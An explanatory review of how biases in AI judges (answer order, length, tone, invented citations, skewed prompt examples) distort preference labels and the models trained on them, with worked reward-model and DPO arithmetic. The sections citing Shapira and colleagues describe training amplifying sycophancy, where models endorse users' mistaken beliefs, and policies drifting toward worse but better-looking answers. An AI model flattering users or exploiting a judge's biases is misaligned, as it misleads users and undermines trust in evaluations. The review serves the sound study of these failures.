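# Systematic biases in AI preference judgements and their effect on training from AI feedback

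## How AI verdicts become training labels, and the three ways they can be wrong

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. This training alone does not make it answer questions helpfully, summarise documents well or decline dangerous requests, so developers add a stage based on comparisons. For each of many prompts, a rater records which of two outputs is better, and training then makes outputs like the winners more probable. The raters used to be paid humans, but developers increasingly use another model, called the judge, to compare or score the outputs. Its verdicts are called AI feedback. Most judges are language models. For images or recordings of a robot's movements, developers use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

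Cost explains much of the change from human to AI labelling. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that labelling by a language model costs less than a tenth as much as labelling by people, and they found little loss in quality. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from the same model without preference training 71% of the time. The figure for a model trained on human feedback was 73%, and evaluators had no clear favourite when they compared the two trained models directly.

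A judge that does well on average can still make systematic errors. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) list three biases that earlier work found in language-model judges: they favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. The harm from such a bias depends on the kind of error behind it. Two judges that are wrong equally often can push the models they train in opposite directions.

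### From a verdict to a trained model

The process starts with a prompt and two outputs, usually both written by the policy, which is the model about to be trained. The judge receives these with an instruction to pick the better output. In the procedure of Lee and colleagues, the judge's input ends with an unfinished line for the number of the preferred response. The researchers take the probabilities that the judge assigns to continuing with "1" and with "2" and rescale them to sum to one. The result, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is a soft label. Other developers keep only the winner, which gives a hard label. Some let the judge write out its reasoning before it answers. All these methods produce a preference label, which records which output the judge rated better and sometimes by how much.

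Developers then have two main ways of using the labels. The older one goes through a reward model, a separate model that gives each output a single score. To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Inverting σ turns a probability back into a reward difference, which equals the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the labels as well as possible.

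Reinforcement learning follows. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Left unchecked this would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, however strange, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

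where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

policy(output) ∝ reference(output) × exp(r(output) / β)

Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β makes the factor steep. (Notation varies between papers, and some write β for the inverse of this weight.)

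Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. If the best policy has the form just given, then the reward must equal β × log(policy/reference) plus a constant that is the same for every output to a prompt. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the constant cancel and leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(policy(winner)/reference(winner)) − log(policy(loser)/reference(loser)) ] )

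Xia and colleagues explain that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum when the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. In theory, a wrong label therefore has the same effect under either method, although real training runs may differ. Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge directly during reinforcement learning, with its 1-to-10 rating of each output as the reward. The judge's errors then enter training without the averaging over many labels that a reward model performs.

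### Surface features and task-relevant properties

A task-relevant property makes an output better at the task, such as the correctness of an arithmetic answer or how close a robot's movement brings it to the goal. A surface feature is easy to detect and does not itself make the output better. Length, bullet points, a confident tone, familiar wording and the look of an image can be surface features. Position can be one too, although it comes only from how the developer laid out the comparison.

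Whether a property is relevant depends on the task, so no fixed list can settle it. In the dialogue datasets that Lee and colleagues used, annotators chose the more informative and honest response for the helpfulness task and the safer response for the harmlessness task. Step-by-step detail in an answer about a dangerous procedure would count in its favour under the first instruction and against it under the second. Headings and tables help a reader who has to look something up, but add nothing to a condolence letter. Even length can be relevant, if the user asked for a full treatment or set a limit.

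Surface features also tend to correlate with quality. A longer answer often contains more of what the user needed, so a judge that relied on length would agree with careful human raters on many ordinary pairs. Bias here means giving a feature more weight than the task warrants, and it does harm on pairs where the worse answer has more of that feature.

### Three kinds of error

For a pair of outputs A and B, let p be the probability that a reliable human rater prefers A. The human rater is the standard here for convenience, although people have biases too.

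**Random label noise** flips labels with a fixed probability e, whatever the pair contains. A might win because the rater preferred it and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped. Together these give a new probability of

e + (1 − 2e)p

which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use as their model of noisy preferences. Subtracting one half shows what the flips do. The distance of the new probability from one half is (1 − 2e) times the old distance. As long as e is below one half, the distance shrinks and keeps its sign. The better output still wins most of the time, only less clearly.

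With **difficulty-dependent error**, the error rate varies from pair to pair instead of being a constant e. Two nearly identical summaries might have a rate of 0.4, and a good summary paired with gibberish a rate of 0.02. The argument above doesn't require e to be the same for every pair, so it holds for each pair separately. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove the general version for classification. They show that if every example has its own flip rate, and every rate is below one half, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the clean ones. Here, an example is a pair of outputs and its label is the verdict on that pair.

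**Directional bias** works differently. It adds a term to the reward difference itself:

P(judge prefers A) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B)) )

Here f measures some feature, such as length, and b is the weight that the judge wrongly gives it. If A is both better and longer, the bias only makes the correct verdict more likely. If A is better but shorter, the added term offsets the true margin. If it exceeds that margin, the judge picks the worse output more often than not.

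Collecting more labels has a different effect in each case. Under random noise, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of e + (1 − 2e)p, and whether that value is above or below one half gives the right order. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a corrected DPO loss for which the bound on the error still shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, but is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2e). When 20% of labels are flipped, that factor is about 1.7, so reaching the same bound takes nearly three times as many labels. At 40%, it takes twenty-five times as many. Their proof assumes a known flip rate and a simple class of policies, and they report that uncorrected DPO performs considerably worse when noise is high.

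When the judge has a directional bias, each label is drawn from a distorted probability, so collecting more labels brings the estimate closer to r + b × f instead of the true reward r. Because r + b × f is also a valid reward function, a Bradley–Terry reward model can fit the biased verdicts with no leftover error to alert the developer. Random flips are easier to notice in this respect. Suppose three outputs have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the judge flips 20% of labels at random. Fitting the two neighbouring pairs requires reward gaps of 0.57 each, or 1.14 in total, but fitting the outer pair requires a gap of 0.99, so no set of three scores fits all three comparisons.

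Im and Grigas (2023) reached a similar but more general result in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They studied classification where the chance that a label is flipped depends on both the example and its true label. Directional bias fits this description because a judge that favours length mostly flips verdicts that should have gone to the shorter answer. They conclude that without clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, no method can reduce the worst-case error below a level proportional to the average noise rate. A developer who has only biased verdicts cannot use them to measure the bias.

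The reassurance about difficulty-dependent error needs two qualifications. First, Menon and colleagues show that, in general, the noise preserves only which side of one half a label's probability falls on. It does not preserve the margins, which reinforcement learning uses. Second, their result assumes a model flexible enough to fit each example separately, and a reward model is more restricted because it must summarise every output in one score.

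The restriction matters when difficulty is correlated with a surface feature. Suppose all pairs have the same gap in quality and the same gap in length, and reliable raters pick the better answer 90% of the time. The judge's flip rate is 5% when the better answer is the longer one and 40% when it is the shorter one, so the judge picks the better answer 86% and 58% of the time. A reward model with one weight for quality and one for length fits these figures exactly by assigning 1.07 to the quality gap and 0.75 to the length gap. On a new pair with half the quality gap and the same length gap, quality contributes only 0.53 and length still contributes 0.75, so the reward model can prefer a longer, worse answer even though the judge's errors never reversed the majority on any training pair.

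Terms in the literature do not clearly distinguish these cases. Work on robot learning uses "feature-dependent noise" for any error whose probability depends on features of the pair. That covers both difficulty-dependent error and directional bias, although *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) assumes in its formal definition that the flip rate is the same whichever output comes first.

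The word "systematic" can mislead, because a systematic error in ratings can do less harm than random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on ratings with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and tested the effect of a "systematic shift" in the ratings. With the shift applied to every rating in the training data, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.846, against 0.843 with clean ratings. The score fell to 0.757 when half the ratings were replaced with random ones, and to 0.532, barely above chance, when all of them were.

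This experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate random errors in ratings, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a judge that adds half a level whenever an answer contains bullet points. The error it tested, though described as systematic, moved each rating one level up or down with equal probability, so it had no net direction and no connection with anything in the responses. It also could not reverse a verdict, because moving a slight preference by one level produces at worst a tie.

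### What training does with a reward error

Training can magnify a reward error, because the formula for the best policy divides the reward by β and puts the result in an exponent. The odds of output A relative to output B therefore change by a factor of exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.3 changes the odds by a factor of about 20. A β of 0.1 is ordinary; *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), for example, used it in a DPO experiment on film reviews.

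Suppose a policy can give one of two answers to a prompt, and the worse answer has a true reward 0.5 below the better one. Reliable human raters would pick the worse answer with probability σ(−0.5), or 0.38. Now suppose a judge adds 0.8 to the worse answer's reward because it is longer. The reward difference becomes +0.3, and the judge picks the worse answer with probability 0.57. Someone who read a few dozen of the judge's verdicts on such pairs could easily miss this bias. The table shows its effect after training at β = 0.1, alongside two cases of undirected noise on the same pair. The last column assumes that the policy gave the worse answer 10% of the time before training.

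| Source of the labels | Probability that the worse answer wins | Fitted reward difference | Effect of training on its relative odds | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable human raters | 0.38 | −0.50 | divided by 148 | under 0.1% |
| 20% random flips | 0.43 | −0.30 | divided by 19 | 0.6% |
| 40% flips, as on a hard pair | 0.48 | −0.10 | divided by 2.7 | 4% |
| Directional bias of +0.8 | 0.57 | +0.30 | multiplied by 20 | 69% |

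Even when noise flips 40% of the labels, training still moves the policy towards the better answer, though much less than it should. Directional bias reverses the training signal, so the policy moves towards the worse answer.

The number of wrong labels does not explain the contrast. Random flips at 20% change 20 labels in every hundred. The biased judge can raise the worse answer's wins from 38 in a hundred to 57 by changing about as many, if all the changes favor the worse answer. Both judges would agree with the human raters about 80% of the time, so a developer who compared only their agreement rates would have no reason to prefer either.

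All the figures in the table assume that the reward model fits this particular pair exactly. Real reward models share their parameters across thousands of prompts and fit any one pair only roughly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how close the fit must be for the argument to hold. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, using labels from people, but the mathematics is the same for AI labels. It defines the tilt as the average log-odds by which the labels favour answers with the unwanted property over answers without it. The average reward gap between the two groups is at least the tilt minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a tilt of 0.3, as in the example, and probabilities between 0.1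 and 0.9, an average error of 0.02 still guarantees a positive gap. An error of 0.03 removes the guarantee, though the bias may remain.

Hard labels can make a bias worse than the table suggests. If a judge gives the worse output a 57% chance of being the better one and always returns its more probable answer, the worse output wins 100 comparisons in a hundred instead of 57. Fitting those labels exactly would require an infinite reward difference. Xia and colleagues note that DPO tends to overfit when preferences are nearly deterministic, to the point of ignoring the KL penalty. Soft labels, like those Lee and colleagues used, preserve the judge's uncertainty if its probabilities reflect it.

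Small shifts add up in the same way. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace how a modest but consistent change in labels would affect a reward model. If a response's chance of winning rises by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the annotations, its overall chance rises by three points, say from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the response a reward advantage of 0.12. That hardly matters for one pair, but if the shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, the reward model learns a standing bonus for a type of response. At β = 0.1, that bonus multiplies the response's relative odds by more than three. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis about human raters working under strain. Their numbers are illustrative, and they have not measured any such shift in real labels. But the step from labels to reward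 needs only the Bradley–Terry model, so it applies equally to an AI judge's verdicts.

How far a bias spreads also depends on what the policy tended to say before training. For any property that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the change in its frequency is proportional to the initial share of answers with the property multiplied by the share without it. A very rare property therefore tends to grow little. The direction of the change depends on the average of exp(r/β) within each group, which gives great weight to the highest rewards. Under weak optimisation, the group with the higher mean reward becomes more common, but under strong optimisation a few answers with extremely high rewards can make their group more common even if its mean reward is lower. A developer who checks only mean rewards may therefore predict the wrong direction.

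### Three ways to detect a directional bias

The overall agreement rate does not distinguish biased judges from noisy ones, so researchers construct pairs on which bias and noise would be expected to produce different verdicts.

Swapping the order of the outputs is the easiest test to run. The researcher shows the judge the same two outputs in both orders. If the verdict follows the position instead of the output, the judge has a position bias. Lee and colleagues found this bias, mostly in smaller judges, and averaged the two results to get the final label.

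Averaging the verdicts from both orders does not quite restore the verdict the judge would have given without position bias. If position adds an amount c to the reward difference d in one order and subtracts it in the other, the averaged probability is [σ(d + c) + σ(d − c)]/2. This is always on the correct side of one half, but closer to it than σ(d) when the judge would otherwise have been fairly sure. Swapping turns a directional bias into something like error that depends on the difficulty of the comparison. Assigning the order at random does the same over a large dataset. The main danger is that position correlates with something else, for instance when the newer model's answer always comes first. Swapping also cannot correct a bias toward a feature of the output itself, such as length, because that feature is the same in both positions.

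**Counterfactual pairs** address those features. The researcher takes one output and produces a second version that differs, as far as possible, in a single feature. For example, the second version might have the same content with bullet points, or be padded with sentences that add no information. Both versions are then equally good at the task, so the true reward difference is close to zero and the judge's log-odds directly measure the bias. If the padded version wins 69% of the time, the bias toward length is 0.8 in units of reward, as in the worked example.

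It is hard to change a text's length or format without also changing its quality. Padding can make a text harder to follow, and bullet points can make it clearer. When that happens, part of the judge's reaction is legitimate. A counterfactual pair isolates a bias only to the extent that the edit left quality unchanged, which someone has to check.

Pairs in which appearance and quality conflict are the closest to the case that does the damage. One output is better at the task, and the other has more of the feature that the researcher suspects of biasing the judge. If reliable raters would pick the better output more often than not, random or difficulty-dependent errors with rates below one half can lower a judge's accuracy on these pairs towards 50%, but not below it. Accuracy clearly below 50% is therefore strong evidence that the judge's errors are directional.

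An accuracy above 50% proves less, because the pairs may be difficult or the bias smaller than the margin in quality. It helps to add a matched set in which appearance and quality agree. With a true margin of 0.5 and a bias of 0.8, the judge picks the better output 79% of the time when the two agree and 43% of the time when they conflict, while human raters would score 62% on both sets. Half the difference between the judge's log-odds on the two sets gives the bias of 0.8. Neither figure measures how often the judge will err on ordinary data, which depends on how often appearance and quality conflict there. A test set built from conflicts will make any biased judge look worse than it does on ordinary data.

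Shapira and colleagues point out that an answer type can win most of its comparisons and still end up with the lower average reward, because the reward depends on log-odds. Suppose answers with some feature win narrowly, with probability 0.55, in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, and almost always lose the tenth, winning with probability 0.02. The nine narrow wins add 1.8 to the total log-odds, and the one heavy loss subtracts 3.9. Counting wins would suggest a bias in favour of the feature, when the reward model had learned a bias against it.

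Their experiments test publicly downloadable reward models on a mixture of counterfactual and conflicting pairs. They took factual questions with known answers and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to endorse the mistake and 64 with an instruction to correct it, then compared the mean rewards. The endorsing responses had the higher mean on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Although both groups responded to the same prompt, their wording differed, so tone or fluency may account for some of the gap.

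They then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. For each prompt, they drew several new answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned model that had not been told to agree or disagree, and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers raised the share of sycophantic answers among those selected on prompts where endorsement had scored higher, and lowered it on the rest.

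## Answer order and answer length in labels for summaries and dialogue

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and giving harmless ones. Their judges came from PaLM 2, a 2023 family of Google language models, and they used the Large version (L) except when testing the effect of size. For summaries, they gave the judge the post and both candidate summaries and asked it to explain which was better. They then added its explanation to the prompt before taking the soft label.

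The resulting labels matched the human choice on 78% of pairs. Human annotators of the same dataset agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, but the two figures may not be comparable because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident.

In dialogue, as in summarisation, the results for the trained models did not show that AI labels were inferior to human ones. For helpfulness, human evaluators preferred the replies of the model trained on AI feedback to those of the starting model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the model trained on human feedback. For harmlessness, they rated each reply separately and judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, 76% from the model trained on human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

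### The order test

Lee and colleagues also showed each judge model every pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position twice. PaLM 2 L did so on 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S (Small) on 21%, and PaLM 2 XS (Extra Small) on 56%.

These rates alone do not prove a directional bias, since a judge choosing at random would pick the same position in both orders on half of all pairs. But it would pick the first and second positions about equally often. When L picked the same position in both orders, it picked the first 94% of the time. S picked the second 91% of the time, and XS 99% of the time. The bias was therefore directional, and its direction differed between models of the same family. A developer who always listed the newer model's summary first would have given that model an advantage with L as the judge and a disadvantage with XS.

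Averaging the verdicts from the two orders keeps the right winner but can weaken the label substantially. Suppose summary A is better by 0.4 in units of reward, and the judge adds 2 to whichever summary comes first. The judge then prefers A with probability 0.92 when A comes first and 0.17 when A comes second. The average is 0.54, compared with 0.60 for an unbiased judge, and a reward model that fits the average learns a gap of 0.17 instead of 0.4. If the developer keeps only the winner in each order, the pair becomes a tie and the label no longer records that A is better.

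If A is also the shorter summary and the judge gives the longer one a bonus of 0.8, the average falls to 0.46. Averaging does not remove the length bonus, so the verdict is still wrong, though less confident.

Weak labels can still be useful. Lee and colleagues trained a summariser on labels from XS, averaged over both answer orders. These labels matched human choices on only 62.7% of pairs, but evaluators preferred the trained summariser to the starting model 68% of the time. The figure with L as the judge was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the researchers averaged over both orders in each case, the experiment doesn't show how much damage the uncorrected labels would have done.

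PaLM 2 is now several generations old, and order has much less effect on recent judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same comparisons to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Some models change their verdict when they receive an identical prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when the answers swapped places. This difference, which they call the excess, was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. For the newer judges, it was 1 point for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3 each for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 6 each for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5.

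The 18% for PaLM 2 L is a raw rate, not corrected for inconsistency. The raw rates for the 2026 judges run from about 4% to 15%, on different and more varied material. Qwen and Haiku are at the top of that range, but both also changed about 9% of their verdicts when the answers stayed in the same order. Much of the change that a swap test measures in these two judges is therefore inconsistency that favours neither position.

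The same study covers typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. They are far cheaper than 2026 language-model judges, which at the median cost 37 times as much per verdict. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias, with an excess between 8 and 24, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Part of the gap between these models and ordinary judges arises because the excess leaves out verdict changes that also occur when the same question is repeated. Clef, a typed model built on Qwen3.8-27B, never changes its verdict on repetition, so its excess is 14 against Qwen's 6, even though a swap changes about 14% of Clef's verdicts and 15% of Qwen's. Asking in both orders and averaging cancels the position bias of typed models too. This doubles the cost, and it changed their accuracy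 by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

### Length, measured against human choices

Length is harder to test, because a longer answer may be better. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) began with three creative writing prompts, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. They generated 100 answers to each prompt with a small open model and had GPT-4 compare pairs in both orders, counting contradictory verdicts as draws. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. The researchers did not call this a bias, since the longer answers might have been better.

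They therefore turned to a public dataset of dialogues in which a human had already chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the human when the human had chosen the longer reply, and much less often when the human had chosen the shorter one. To put a number on the gap, Saito and colleagues define

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | human chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | human chose the longer)

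Zero means the judge disagrees equally often in both cases, and a negative value means it prefers shorter answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

A judge with no length bias can score well above zero on this measure. Suppose the longer reply is truly better in 70% of pairs, and human labels are wrong 15% of the time at random. Two such annotators would agree on about 75% of pairs, roughly the level in the summary dataset above. A perfect judge would then disagree with 7% of the human choices of longer replies and 29% of the choices of shorter ones, because a larger share of those choices are mistakes. Its verbosity bias would be 0.22. Human error may therefore account for a good deal of GPT-4's 0.328.

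The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because random errors by the judge pull the measure towards zero. Noisier judgements therefore cannot explain GPT-3.5's higher score, and it probably did rely more on length. Saito and colleagues also warn that the measure only records which answer is longer, not by how much, so opposite tendencies at small and large differences in length can cancel out.

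Human evaluators also tend to prefer longer answers, which affects the results of Lee and colleagues. Training increased the average summary length from 132 characters for the starting model to 164 after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The win rate fell from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the same correction lowered the win rates by only two or three points.

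AI labels still perform about as well as human ones after the correction for length, but half or more of the apparent gain in summary quality was associated with length. Some of that part may have been real, because thirty extra characters can hold a fact that the shorter summary left out, and the correction removes the credit for that fact along with any credit for padding. Lee and colleagues call the correction method imperfect.

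### When length deserves weight

Saito and colleagues argue that a good judge should take length into account, unlike attributes such as gender or race, which should never influence a verdict. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *JudgeProfile* that no single weight is right everywhere. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and asked 21 judges to pick an overall winner in each pair. The judges also separately compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. The researchers could then examine how well the crude rule "pick the response with more of this attribute" matched each dataset's own labels.

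More verbose responses tend to be preferred in the Nectar dataset but rejected in the PPE Best-of-K dataset. A judge that consistently favours long answers would therefore look well aligned on Nectar and badly biased on PPE Best-of-K.

This contrast does not prove that length makes the answers in Nectar better. Nectar's labels come from GPT-4's rankings, so they may reflect the same preference for length that is under investigation. The labels in PPE Best-of-K depend on whether a response passes a benchmark with checkable answers. On such questions, a long response may have strayed from the problem, and it gets no credit for thoroughness. To decide whether length is a surface feature in a given dataset, a developer needs labels from a source that does not share the judge's preferences.

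Cao and colleagues also examined where disagreements between judges arise, setting aside two judges with severe position bias. Among the other 19, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Most judges can tell which answer is wordier, but they differ in how this affects their verdicts. The researchers describe each judge by a logistic regression that predicts its overall verdict from its attribute comparisons. The regression's weight on verbosity corresponds to b in the formula for directional bias.

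Judges' disagreements come only partly from weighing the same perceptions differently. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66.0% of the time, and an error on correctness matters more than an error on most of the other 86 attributes. Still, refitting the weights to each dataset's labels, without changing the attribute comparisons, raised average agreement on unseen pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%. The gain is in agreement with whatever produced the labels, which for Nectar is GPT-4.

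### Which biases remain in current judges

Lukassen and colleagues also tested for biases other than order. They took their tests from CALM, a catalogue of judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, and added three of their own. Each test changes one thing about a comparison whose better answer is known. In the tests of padding and tone, both original answers reach the correct result, but one explains it less clearly. The table gives the excess, in verdicts per 100, for the tests that affected judges most.

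| Change to the comparison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
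| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak one's on the better | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |

Padding an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, but it makes the 2026 judges less likely to do so. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 95% when the better one was. Padding the better answer lowers the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 97% to 85%, and that of GPT-6.1 Sol from 94% to 75%. On this test, the newer judges' labels are biased against long-winded answers, the opposite of what the older literature would lead a developer to expect.

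The test covers only padding, though, which GPT-4-Turbo added under instructions to write redundant sentences with no new information. A judge that penalises filler may still favour an answer whose extra length comes from more detail, especially as the judge is told to consider depth and detail and to ignore length. Filler also makes an explanation harder to follow, and the two answers differed mainly in clarity to begin with, so some of the reversed verdicts may be fair.

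The same doubt applies even more strongly to emotional tone, the largest effect in the table. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was rewritten, the 2026 judges chose it a median of only 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. One angry version of an arithmetic solution opens with the writer asking whether they really have to spell it out. Many human readers would mark that down too, and Lukassen and colleagues collected no human verdicts on the rewritten pairs. Judges that disliked the citations weren't clearly wrong either, since all the citations were fake and some were implausible.

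Stronger judges are therefore less biased in only some respects. Order, claimed majorities and famous names have lost most of their influence. But averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge has an excess of 9.7, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. Of the five newer judges, GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest average, at 11.3, and is the most affected by both padding and tone.

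The typed models' probabilities also show how sure a judge was before the change. Excluding tone and citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, against 3% of those above 0.9. The formula for directional bias predicts this pattern. Discarding unsure verdicts would remove many of these errors, but tone and citations on the better answer also overturned confident verdicts.

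Counting only changed verdicts also understates the effect on training. When the answers were swapped or a citation was added to one of them, the median typed model's verdict stayed the same but its probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts. Soft labels pass these shifts on to the reward model.

### Examples in the judge's prompt

The developer's instructions can also bias a judge. Many prompts include a few worked examples with the verdicts filled in. When Lee and colleagues added eight examples to a prompt for judging summaries, agreement with human choices fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of verdicts in the examples matters. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a model's answer to a question about a video with a reference answer, then accepted or rejected it. They kept the answers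 fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt.

Two annotators, with another language model to settle their disagreements, accepted 56.5% of 200 answers in one dataset and 63.5% of 200 in a second. With three accepted examples and one rejected, the judge accepted 86.0% and 83.0%. With one accepted example and three rejected, it accepted 58.0% and 64.0%, about as many as with balanced examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so accepted examples strengthen this tendency while rejected ones have to counteract it. They did not record the probabilities needed to test this explanation.

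Some of the evidence is weak because each direction was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with more acceptances also had a different mix of question types. But a smaller experiment that used one example instead of four found an effect in the same direction, and its question types did not correspond to the verdicts.

The effect on training depends on how the developer uses the judge's verdicts. In the first dataset, the judge accepted 66 of 87 bad answers when its examples were skewed towards acceptance, compared with 33 when they were skewed towards rejection. With the acceptance-skewed set, its acceptance rate was still 18 percentage points higher for good answers than for bad ones, within the range of 17 to 36 points for the other three sets. The skew mainly made the judge more lenient towards all answers, which inflates benchmark scores and lets more bad answers through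 a filter. If the judge instead scored two answers to the same prompt, leniency that raised both scores equally would not change which answer scored higher. Ahmad and colleagues did not test judges that choose between two answers, where the corresponding risk would be a set of examples in which the first answer usually wins.

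## Judges tested on pairs where the better-looking answer is worse

When a researcher pads or rewrites an answer, it is often unclear whether the new version is still as good, and so whether a judge that stops preferring it is wrong. Pairs in which only one answer does what the user asked avoid this problem. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 such pairs. The natural set has 100 pairs from existing preference datasets, after the researchers edited or discarded any in which neither answer was objectively better. The adversarial set has the other 319, in which the wrong answer usually looks better.

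### Building the adversarial pairs

For the largest group, 134 pairs, the researchers took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a related but different one. A weak model with 7 billion parameters answered the original instruction. For the wrong answer, they used the dataset's own response to the related instruction, which came from a stronger model or a person. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and the right answer is simply "96". The related instruction asks how to calculate the surface area of any cube, so the wrong answer explains the general formula in two full sentences and never gives a number. (The weak model had actually answered 144, and the researchers corrected it by hand.)

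For one smaller group of pairs, GPT-4 invented the related instruction, and for another it wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer directly. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs themselves. In one of them, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer is that there was an independence referendum, while the wrong one describes the region's culture, economy and political tensions at length without mentioning the vote.

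The researchers then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. On a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two experts who had not helped to build the set chose the same answer 95% of the time, so the pairs are not hard for a careful reader.

The adversarial pairs were hard for the judges of 2023. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 32.0%, though the filter had selected pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong. Adding rules to the prompt, such as checking first whether an answer carries out the instruction, raised GPT-4's adversarial score to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also had to explain its reasoning before the verdict, as Lee and colleagues required of their judge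 for summaries, the score dropped to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned further towards the better-looking answer.

### Fifty judges below one half

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges, models whose parameters anyone can download, on the adversarial pairs. After averaging over both answer orders, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, compared with a median of 89% on the easy split. Without averaging, agreement on the adversarial pairs was 48.3%. A verdict that depends only on position is right half the time by chance, so position bias had raised this score towards 50% and hidden part of the judges' bias towards better-looking answers.

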